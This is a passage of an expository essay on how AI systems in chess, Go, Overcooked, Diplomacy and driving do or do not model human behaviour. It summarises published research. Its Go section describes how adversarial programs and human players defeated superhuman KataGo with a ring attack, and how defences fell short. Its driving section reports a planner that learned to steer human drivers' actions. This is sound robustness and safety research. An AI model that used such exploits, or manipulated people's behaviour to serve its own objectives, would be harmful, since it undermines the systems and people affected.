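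The larger of the two models played legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, each one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just repeating games from memory.

If k stands for the players' skill, h for the game so far and m for the next move, the best prediction is

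P(m | h) = Σₖ P(m | h, k) P(k | h)

Suppose a weak player would take a poisoned pawn 60 per cent of the time and a strong player 10 per cent (these numbers are invented). If half of all players are weak, the best forecast for an unknown player is a 35 per cent chance of taking it. Now suppose the player has already made an error that weak players make 30 per cent of the time and strong players 5 per cent. The probability that the player is weak rises to about 86 per cent, and the forecast rises to about 53 per cent. A network trained to predict the next move gains accuracy by doing something equivalent to this calculation, even if no one tells it that players differ in skill.

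Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probe had to tell players with Lichess ratings below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the trained network and 69.3 per cent on an untrained network of the same design. The task was easy because it left out players rated between 1550 and 2050. When Karvonen tried to predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

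A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the network's estimate of skill and measured the effect on its play. He averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added the difference, a "skill vector", to the network's activity during new games. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger model's score against Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. Subtracting the vector lowered the score to 11.9 per cent.

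The drop alone might only mean that the change had damaged the network, although it still made legal moves more than 98 per cent of the time. A second test is harder to explain as damage. When games began with 20 random moves, the model scored only 16.7 per cent, and adding the skill vector raised its score to 43.2 per cent. The skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of such openings as the work of weak players. Karvonen's explanation is that the model judged the players to be weak and continued the games as they would, although it was capable of better moves.

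This is a clear case of an unintended human model, though a simple one. An estimate of skill is part of a behavioural model, not a psychological one. It may not even refer to a player, since it also came out low after 20 random moves that nobody chose. This suggests that it tracks the quality of the moves so far.

Modelling the writer would also help a language model predict ordinary text, since the next word depends on the writer's age, education, mood and purpose as well as on the subject. It is harder to establish whether language models form an estimate of the writer, as Karvonen's model did of the player. In 2024 researchers trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta, to identify a user's age, gender, education and social status from a conversation, and reported accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether this showed an internal model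 of the user. A simple classifier that counted words and short strings of letters in the user's messages, without a language model, also scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The users were role-played and their wording revealed the attribute, so the published accuracies don't establish whether the chatbot models its user. A better test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

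The same criticism applies to Karvonen's 90.5 per cent. An untrained network is a weak baseline, and a classifier that counted common moves might have done better than 69.3 per cent. His case depends mostly on the change in play.

### Good moves and human moves

Maia is a chess program designed from the start to model human players. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used AlphaZero's design but trained it on human games from Lichess instead of self-play. They trained nine versions to predict the move a person made, which was often not the best move. Each version learned from 12 million games between players in a different rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900.

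"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" compares Maia, a chess program trained on human games, with Stockfish and with Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. For players rated around 1900, the best version of Stockfish predicted 41.1 per cent of moves, the best version of Leela 46 per cent and the best version of Maia 52.9 per cent. Leela had never been trained on a human game, but it could predict nearly half the moves of good amateurs because good players often find the good move. Much of human behaviour in chess therefore follows from the game itself, and a program needs data about people only to predict the rest.

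Most of that remainder concerns how people fall short. Game sites commonly weaken a chess program by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this didn't make Stockfish play like a weak person. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. One version of Leela matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was most accurate for players rated close to those whose games it had learned from. Adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because search finds consequences that people miss.

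Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, which raises the question of whether it has a psychological model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) classifies Maia as a system that doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. That describes Maia's design, but a network could learn to model this thinking without being designed to. As with the orbit models, accuracy alone can't show whether Maia learned which positions go wrong for players rated 1300 or what those players fail to notice.

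*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks for predicting human moves with a single model. The 2025 paper reports that a method representing players' behaviour more explicitly improved prediction of their moves by 25 per cent.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A perfect player would have no habits that an opponent could exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether self-play produces such players by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

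In ordinary self-play, a program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does. Wang and colleagues' adversary instead used a copy of KataGo's network to predict the reply whenever its search reached KataGo's turn. The adversary therefore had a behavioural model of its opponent.

The first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used search, the adversary's success depended on how well it modelled KataGo. With KataGo examining eight positions before each move, the adversary won 15 per cent of games using a model that left out KataGo's search, and 88 per cent using a model that included it.

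Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another adversary. It learned to let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then to capture the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

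Amateurs easily beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This cycle, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, shows that KataGo is far from the minimax strategy. A player's *exploitability* is the gap between V and what the best possible opponent could win against that player. Idealised forms of self-play provably reduce exploitability to zero, but the versions that people can run on a game as large as Go do not.

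One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from records of the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat any opponent almost every time. Other people have since used the attack against several more Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

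KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence. The table gives the results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. The figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the safety institute FAR.AI.

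| Defended program | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further ring positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% |

Each program faced a different attacker, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that none was secure, even with far more search than superhuman play requires. The defences still made some attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Human players can also still carry out some of the attacks, though one win against the December 2023 network, in the records of *Adversarial policies in Go*, came when KataGo was using almost no search.

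### A missing human model or too little variety?

When people beat KataGo in this way, it loses because it misjudges the board, not because it doesn't understand people. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often corrected this estimate only one move before it lost the ring. A program that judged the position correctly would save its stones without knowing who was playing or why.

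Human games would probably not have helped much either, because a model trained on them would have learned that people hardly ever play this way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the attack before them. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimates that large rings of this kind probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

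Narrow experience explains more of the weakness to ring attacks. A program that practises only against itself meets only the positions that its own style of play produces, and if both sides misjudge rings, neither will learn to attack them. The theorems on world models allow for such gaps, since an agent that can tolerate some failure can leave out rare events. Wu suggested that the convolutional network also contributed. It may count a group's *liberties*, the empty points next to its stones, by passing totals from neighbour to neighbour, which would count the same liberties repeatedly when the stones form a ring. But the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so this can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because the program faces only one opponent, which is equally strong and reasons the same way.

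More varied practice hasn't solved the problem so far. The program from the nine rounds faced many kinds of ring and beat every earlier attacker, but then lost to new ones. Human players see only slight differences between these attacks and find them all about equally easy to stop. The program seems to have learned a separate defence for each version, whereas an amateur learns one idea. The weakness therefore comes from limited experience and poor generalisation from it, and a model of people wouldn't fix either.

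A model of the opponent could still reduce the damage. The versions of KataGo in these experiments did not change between games, so they could keep losing in the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program as an attacker searches for weaknesses. Such a program would have to learn from its opponents' play, and on a public server many opponents are people. An imperfect player can therefore gain from a behavioural model of humans even in Go, where a perfect player could use one only to win by more or to recover from a handicap.

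## Diplomacy and Overcooked, where partners and rivals are people

A chess program that plays soundly can only benefit from its opponent's mistakes, but when a program and a human are partners, the human's mistakes hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program assumes the human will make the best move against it, so it chooses the branch that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it expects the human to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, and gets only 1 when the human does something else.

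Even a partner who makes no mistakes can cause trouble, because many joint tasks have several equally good solutions. Suppose two players walk towards each other in a corridor and get past if both pick the same side, and people pick left 90 per cent of the time. In self-play, "both left" and "both right" each work every time, so accidents early in training decide which one a system settles on. If it settles on left, it will match a person 90 per cent of the time, and if it settles on right, 10 per cent. Averaged over many such systems, the success rate is

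½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

A system that follows the convention goes left and matches its human partner 90 per cent of the time. More self-play can't close this gap, because the self-play system already scores perfectly with itself and nothing in the rules favours left. It lacks only one fact about people, which the simplest behavioural model would supply.

Real systems also settle on arbitrary conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, programs that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues point out that no human partner would immediately understand this.

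A system can partly make up for not knowing the convention if it meets the same person repeatedly. Suppose nine people in ten always go left and the tenth always goes right. A system that picks a side at random at the first meeting and then copies its partner succeeds half the time at first and every time after that, so it averages 95 per cent over ten meetings. A system that knows the convention but never adapts averages 90 per cent, and one that knows the convention and adapts averages 99 per cent. Much of the research on Overcooked is about how far adapting to a partner can replace knowing about people in advance.

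### Training with an imitation of a person

Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it, and each delivery earns the pair 20 points. This version has five kitchens. In one, Coordination Ring, the players collide unless they move around a central counter in the same direction. In another, Forced Coordination, neither player can finish a soup alone.

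Some of the agents used no data about people. One learned by self-play, another came from a population of three agents that trained with each other, and a third computed the best joint plan and assumed that its partner would follow it. Carroll and colleagues also made an imitation of a human player by *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation as its partner. They had recordings of about 16 games between people for each kitchen, and used half of them to build a second imitation for testing.

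When paired with the test imitation, the self-play agent did far worse than with a copy of itself and struggled to match even the plain imitation. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online, and each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model outscored the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

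The overall advantage was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues excluded games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents failed in much the same way as in the corridor. In Coordination Ring they usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. People learned to work around these habits but the test imitation couldn't adapt, which may be why the gap was smaller with people.

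The model of humans behind the better agent was crude. It got stuck so often that Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made it move at random after three steps in the same place, and it predicted people poorly in two kitchens. A planner that relied on one model trained to imitate people often fell into endless loops when its partner was a second such model.

Carroll and colleagues also raise another explanation. The imitation behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it has to cope with a wider range of situations. That variety might have helped, rather than the imitation's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population agent should also have been more robust and still did badly, but a population of three offers little variety.

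### Varied partners and no human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested training with a larger and more varied set of partners. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting numbers, so that they could settle on different conventions. They kept three snapshots of each agent: at the start, when it acted at random; at the point where it earned about half its final reward; and at the end. A new agent then trained with all 96 snapshots. The snapshots no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. Its network had a memory, so it could use a partner's earlier moves to decide what to do next.

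In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup than any other teams, including those with an agent trained by Carroll and colleagues' method, which uses an imitation of people. Participants also preferred the new agent, though only narrowly over the one trained with the imitation (p = 0.047). As in Carroll and colleagues' study, the agent trained with the imitation beat plain self-play. Training with a human model therefore helped in both studies, but training with varied artificial partners helped more in the second.

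The new agent benefited most from training with weak partners, which were earlier snapshots of the self-play agents. In tests with an imitation of a human player, its teams delivered 10.6 soups a game, but only 4.7 if it had trained without those snapshots. Raising the number of self-play agents from 32 to 128 added almost nothing. People in the trial stood still much of the time, as poorly trained programs do and expert ones don't, so an agent trained only with experts had never practised with partners like them.

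This is strong evidence that a system can work well with people without learning about people in particular, at least in a small kitchen. But the human model it beat was weak, built from half of only five recordings per kitchen, and Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work even better. They also used some information about people in the design, because they chose the number of partners by testing agents with an imitation of a human.

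A developer who withholds human data from a system also can't assume that it will be unable to model people. Suppose an agent works out from its partner's first few steps that the partner is going clockwise, and predicts the next step. If the partner is a person, the agent is using a behavioural model of that person, even though it learned to build such models from other programs. Strouse and colleagues studied only their agents' behaviour, so the new agent may have been predicting its partners or just reacting to them.

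Training with varied partners helps less when people want something that none of the partners wanted. The 2023 paper *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes, in a kitchen that has both. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method added onions to the tomatoes and made soup that was worth nothing. The paper's remedy is to train with partners that have many possible human preferences, even ones that lower the score. But designers must then know or guess what people might prefer, which brings back information about people. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method needs a known and fixed reward, and may produce poor partners if people approach the task differently.

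Later studies have made varied training more effective. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in Coordination Ring. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score with an expert human partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with varied, imperfect partners also helped agents play with 40 people, although scores were generally lower than in games between programs.

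*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains an agent with varied kitchens as well as varied partners. Carroll and colleagues had proposed a similar experiment in 2019, because an agent that must handle any kitchen might need more general habits, closer to those of people. The 2026 agent never trained in the five standard kitchens, but it outscored agents that did, both when paired with unfamiliar programs and when paired with imitations of people.

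But explicitly estimating a partner's strategy does not always help. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested two agents that learned such estimates. In the Forced Coordination layout, both did worse than an agent that had simply trained with a varied population of partners.

The newer results make the rival explanation more plausible for Overcooked, since variety seems to provide most of what an agent needs there. But they all come from the same small game, which has few conventions to learn and usually gives both players the same goal.

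### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy has far more conventions than Overcooked. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Two players who would both gain from an attack must agree on who attacks, who supports and where. In the *no-press* version players can't talk, so they have to work this out from each other's moves.

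Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with a method similar to AlphaZero's. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78 per cent over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player version, which has the same map and rules, its advantage disappeared when it played with agents built on human data. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, scored 11 per cent, below an equal share of 14.3 per cent. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent.

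With seven players, the minimax guarantee no longer applies. Each group can settle into its own *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone. A newcomer with different habits will then offer support that matches nobody's attack. This can happen even to an AI playing with other AIs. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start, each version scored only 3 to 8 per cent in games with six copies of the other.

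They also trained an agent that started from human play and kept choosing from human-like moves during self-play. It scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent against six DORAs, so its knowledge of human conventions helped only when the other players followed them.

### Holding self-play close to human play

A program that starts from human games can still drift away from human play during self-play. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a program on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, report that the self-play made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among imitations of people. They avoided this drift in their own agent, Diplodocus, by penalizing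 departures from human play throughout training.

Let τ be the *anchor policy*, a network's estimate of how often people choose each action, and let π be the policy that a simulated player is choosing. The player maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

Here u is the expected score, D measures how far π is from human play, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the corridor, where people go left 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.11 for a player who always goes left and 2.3 for one who always goes right. If Q(a) is the expected score from action a, given what the others do, the best policy is

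π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Q(a) / λ )

When both sides are equally good, the exponential terms are the same and the policy stays at 90 per cent left. The human convention therefore survives wherever no alternative is better in the game. Suppose the right side is better by 0.2, perhaps because the floor on the left is wet. The player then goes right 12 per cent of the time with λ = 1, 45 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. The smaller λ is, the smaller the advantage needed to overcome a habit.

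The same formula gives a better model of people than pure imitation, which copies too many blunders. It predicts that people mostly follow their habits but tend to avoid moves that would leave them much worse off. People differ in how closely they stick to habit, so the simulated players draw λ from a range of values. Diplodocus uses these players to predict others' moves, but chooses its own with a very small λ, which makes them close to the best response.

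Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Each program played 50 games. One of the programs, BRBot, was trained to play as well as possible against a plain imitation of human play.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
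|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The 10-point gap between BRBot and DORA is more informative, and suggests that a fairly simple behavioural model provides much of the benefit. Without one, DORA still scored about an equal share in a field of mixed ability, but the same method had beaten top players when there was nobody to cooperate with.

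Varied partners might in principle help here as they did in Overcooked. Players can circle a ring in two directions, so 32 independently trained partners will very probably include both. But a game with 20 separate two-way conventions has about a million combinations. An agent that can recognise each convention on its own needn't meet every combination, but Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may require an unrealistic number of partners. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, as of 2022 methods without human data had not been competitive with people in large cooperative settings.

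### Negotiating in English

In ordinary Diplomacy the players also negotiate in private, so a program must share their language as well as their other conventions. Self-play could produce a code that works perfectly between copies of a program, but the code would almost certainly not be English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues therefore gave their agent Cicero a language model trained on human text, as they describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (December 2022). They trained the model, which has 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), first on text from the internet and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

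Cicero decides what to do and say in several steps.

1. A network trained on human games estimates each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation.
2. A planner adjusts these estimates with the same kind of penalty that Diplodocus uses, so that they also reflect what each player stands to gain. A promise counts for less if the player would do better by breaking it.
3. Cicero chooses a good response and a plausible move for the player it is addressing. This pair of planned moves is the *intent* of the message.
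4. The language model writes a message that fits the intent.
5. Filters remove many messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees only on condition that France leaves two territories open, Cicero's planner rejects the condition as too dangerous.

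Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league, where its opponents did not know that it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Cicero had a model of human players and could negotiate, but the league included no version that lacked either, so these scores don't measure how much each contributed.

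Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as inferring players' beliefs and intentions, but its model of people is mostly behavioural. Its "intents" are lists of moves, and it has no separate estimate of whether a message is a lie. It does take some account of what people know. If Cicero and an ally plan an attack in private, it predicts the victim's moves based on the victim not having seen their messages. Cicero needs this small part of a psychological model because a surprise attack fails if the victim knows about it.

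Cicero's planner also accounts only for how its messages will affect moves in the current turn, not later relationships. This was enough in a league that allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation. Bakhtin and colleagues expect slower games to be harder, because players negotiate in more detail. If Cicero broke an agreement with a player, that player might refuse an alliance two game years later, and the planner would not have accounted for that risk.

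## Driving among people

Diplomacy players can take minutes to reach an agreement, but a driver who wants to merge has a few seconds to reach one, usually without words. The road doesn't change in the ten seconds or so that a driver looks ahead, and the car responds predictably to its controls, so most of the uncertainty comes from other people. A wrong guess about what they will do can injure somebody.

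### A robot that expects nobody to make way

The simplest way to plan around people is to treat them as moving obstacles. The planner forecasts where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that stays clear of them all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied how this fails in crowds, which is known as the *freezing robot problem*. Once the scene is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

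Trautman and Krause found that neither the forecasts for individual pedestrians nor their uncertainty had much to do with why robots get stuck in crowds, although uncertainty grows with time and the areas the robot must avoid spread until they block every path. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knew everyone's exact path would go far out of its way unless its planner included a model of cooperation.

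Suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced towards a robot in a corridor four metres wide. The five gaps are each 40 centimetres, too narrow for the robot, which is 60 centimetres wide. A planner that takes the people's paths as fixed will find no way through, however accurate its forecast. But if the two people in the middle each step 15 centimetres aside, the gap between them grows to 70 centimetres and the robot can pass. The planner misses this option because it forecasts where people would walk without the robot but leaves out how they respond to it.

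A simple behavioural model would be enough here, since the robot only needs to predict that people usually make room. Trautman's later thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), studies statistical models of cooperation between people and robots.

### Planning through another driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied the same idea to cars. Let x be the current state of the road, and let u_car and u_human be the next few moves of the car and of a human driver. A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle predicts u_human first and then chooses u_car. Sadigh and colleagues instead make the prediction depend on the car's plan:

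maximise R_car(x, u_car, u*_human(x, u_car)) over u_car

where u*_human(x, u_car) = the u_human that maximises R_human(x, u_car, u_human)

R_car and R_human are reward functions that score how well things go for the car and the human. The planner models the human as choosing the best response to whatever the car does.

Suppose the car needs to change lanes, with the same payoffs as the delivery robot at the possibly blocked route. Merging ahead of a human driver is worth 10 if she brakes and −100 if she doesn't, and merging behind her is always worth 6. If the planner treats her speed as fixed, it will always merge behind, but if it predicts her response, it will merge ahead, because she would rather lose a second than crash. As in the robot's case, the riskier option is better only if its chance of success, here the chance that she brakes, is above about 96 per cent.

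In this design, the planner can't score any of the car's options until the human model has predicted how people will respond to it. The model also allows the car to influence people. In one of Sadigh and colleagues' examples, the car blocks two lanes so that a driver moves into a third. In another, it backs up slightly at an intersection so that the human goes first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres, and the planner has no explicit model of communication. A user study suggested that the car could change what people did. This is a mild form of the influence over people that worries advocates of AI without human models, and it arises because the planner optimises the car's driving.

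A reward function represents what a driver wants, so this is a psychological model, though a very simple one. It does not represent what she has noticed, so in the equations she responds to the car's actual plan, though a real driver may not have seen or understood it.

The longer version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, adds actions that help the car find out about a driver's internal state. The planner receives an extra reward for reducing the uncertainty in the car's estimate of that state. Suppose the estimate gives equal chances that a driver is attentive or distracted. The car would learn nothing by staying where it is, but if it edges towards her lane, an attentive driver would brake 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to about 82 per cent, and if she doesn't, it falls to about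 11 per cent.

### Forecasting from recorded driving

It is difficult to write down what every driver wants, so researchers usually learn models of drivers from recordings. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of the work by Sadigh and others, describes models of drivers learned by imitation. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a much larger-scale study at the self-driving car company Waymo, examines how forecasts of road users' movements improve with more data and computing power.

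The data came from nearly six million runs with a safety driver in control and included no autonomous driving. The total is about 500,000 hours in the summary and 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, in the detailed statistics. The model receives five seconds of history, covering the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users. It then predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users together, which may include pedestrians, cyclists and the car itself.

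The model divides motion into short steps and predicts each one much as a language model predicts the next word:

p(A_t | A_<t, S) = Πₘ p(a_tᵐ | A_<t, S)

Here S is the scene, A_<t contains everyone's previous predicted steps, and a_tᵐ is the next step of road user m. Each road user's next step depends on everyone's previous steps, so a forecast can include a pedestrian who steps back because a car keeps coming. A system with such forecasts can take into account that people may make way.

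Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Their main result is that prediction error falls as a power law of the computing power used in training. The best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.63, and the best number of training examples in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

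The improvement also seemed to level off. A curve that includes a constant error, which no amount of computing power removes, fitted the results much better than a pure power law. Some of that error may be real unpredictability, since two people with the same recent movements can do different things next. But Baniodeh and colleagues also suggest that it could come from limited data or from information the model never receives. For example, its inputs don't include where a pedestrian is looking, which might help predict whether she will cross.

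Better forecasts also led to better driving. When Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to drive a simulated car along a route, failures fell as training compute grew. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or less far than the human driver had. The researchers therefore used human driving both to train the models and to judge their success.

A model trained to forecast from recordings can still misjudge how people will react to the planner's own moves. People often edge into a lane because they see that another driver is letting them in. A model that learns "drivers brake when a car edges in" from such cases may overestimate how many will brake for a car that edges in uninvited. Simulation can't fully test for this mistake if the simulated drivers also learned from recordings. Waymo's simulator mixed replayed road users, who can't react, with simulated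 ones trained by imitation.

### Learning to drive without recorded drivers

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained simulated drivers without any recordings of people driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on variations of eight maps with 136 kilometres of road in total. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, which is equivalent to 9,500 years of driving and almost 180 times the distance in Waymo's recordings. The run took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors and, at the quoted rate of under $5 per million kilometres, cost less than $8,000.

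One network with six million parameters controlled every moving road user, but they did not all behave alike. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied their type, from pedestrians to heavy trucks, along with their size and handling. They also gave each one a different reward,

Rᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ rₖ

where the terms rₖ cover such things as reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights, and the weights wᵢₖ differ at random from one road user to the next. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each road user received its own weights and goal but not anyone else's, so the network had to learn to cope with drivers whose aims it couldn't see. This is the same approach as training with varied partners in Overcooked, with far more variety.

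Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the network on three driving benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses routes with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded drives. On each, the network outscored the best previous system, which had been built for that benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and the team attributed all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged five of them to be avoidable and the network's fault.

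Other groups have had mixed success repeating this. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that their open-source version matches the original's benchmark results. A team in Estonia that built on the same ideas fell short of those results.

The paper overstates how human the traffic was when it describes the recorded scenes as driving among human drivers. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles accelerate and brake according to versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Waymax vehicles follow paths that people once drove, but no person reacts to the car under test. The most striking safety figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from traffic made up entirely of the network's own copies, all set to prioritise safety.

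### People, or road users in general?

The network responds to what other road users are doing. In one test it turned left across oncoming traffic when an approaching vehicle yielded, and waited when the vehicle didn't. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also removed vehicles from a scene one at a time and measured how much the network's choice of action changed. The choice depended on some vehicles far more than others, and a nearby parked car could matter less than a moving one further away. But as with the Overcooked agents, these tests can't show whether the network predicts what others will do or has only learned suitable reactions.

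The network has no memory, and it receives the positions and velocities of other vehicles but not their acceleration. It therefore can't infer from a driver's behaviour at the last three junctions that he is impatient. Anything it infers about him has to come from how the vehicles are moving at that moment. It may have a behavioural model of road users in general, which also works on people to the extent that they drive like some of the simulated drivers.

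That extent seems fairly large. On a benchmark that measures how realistically a system reproduces recorded traffic, the network scored 0.62, higher than several methods trained on human data. Much of the network's driving will be similar to people's whether or not one learned from the other, because both have to stay on the road, avoid collisions and slow down for bends. Leela's chess moves often matched those of good amateurs for the same reason.

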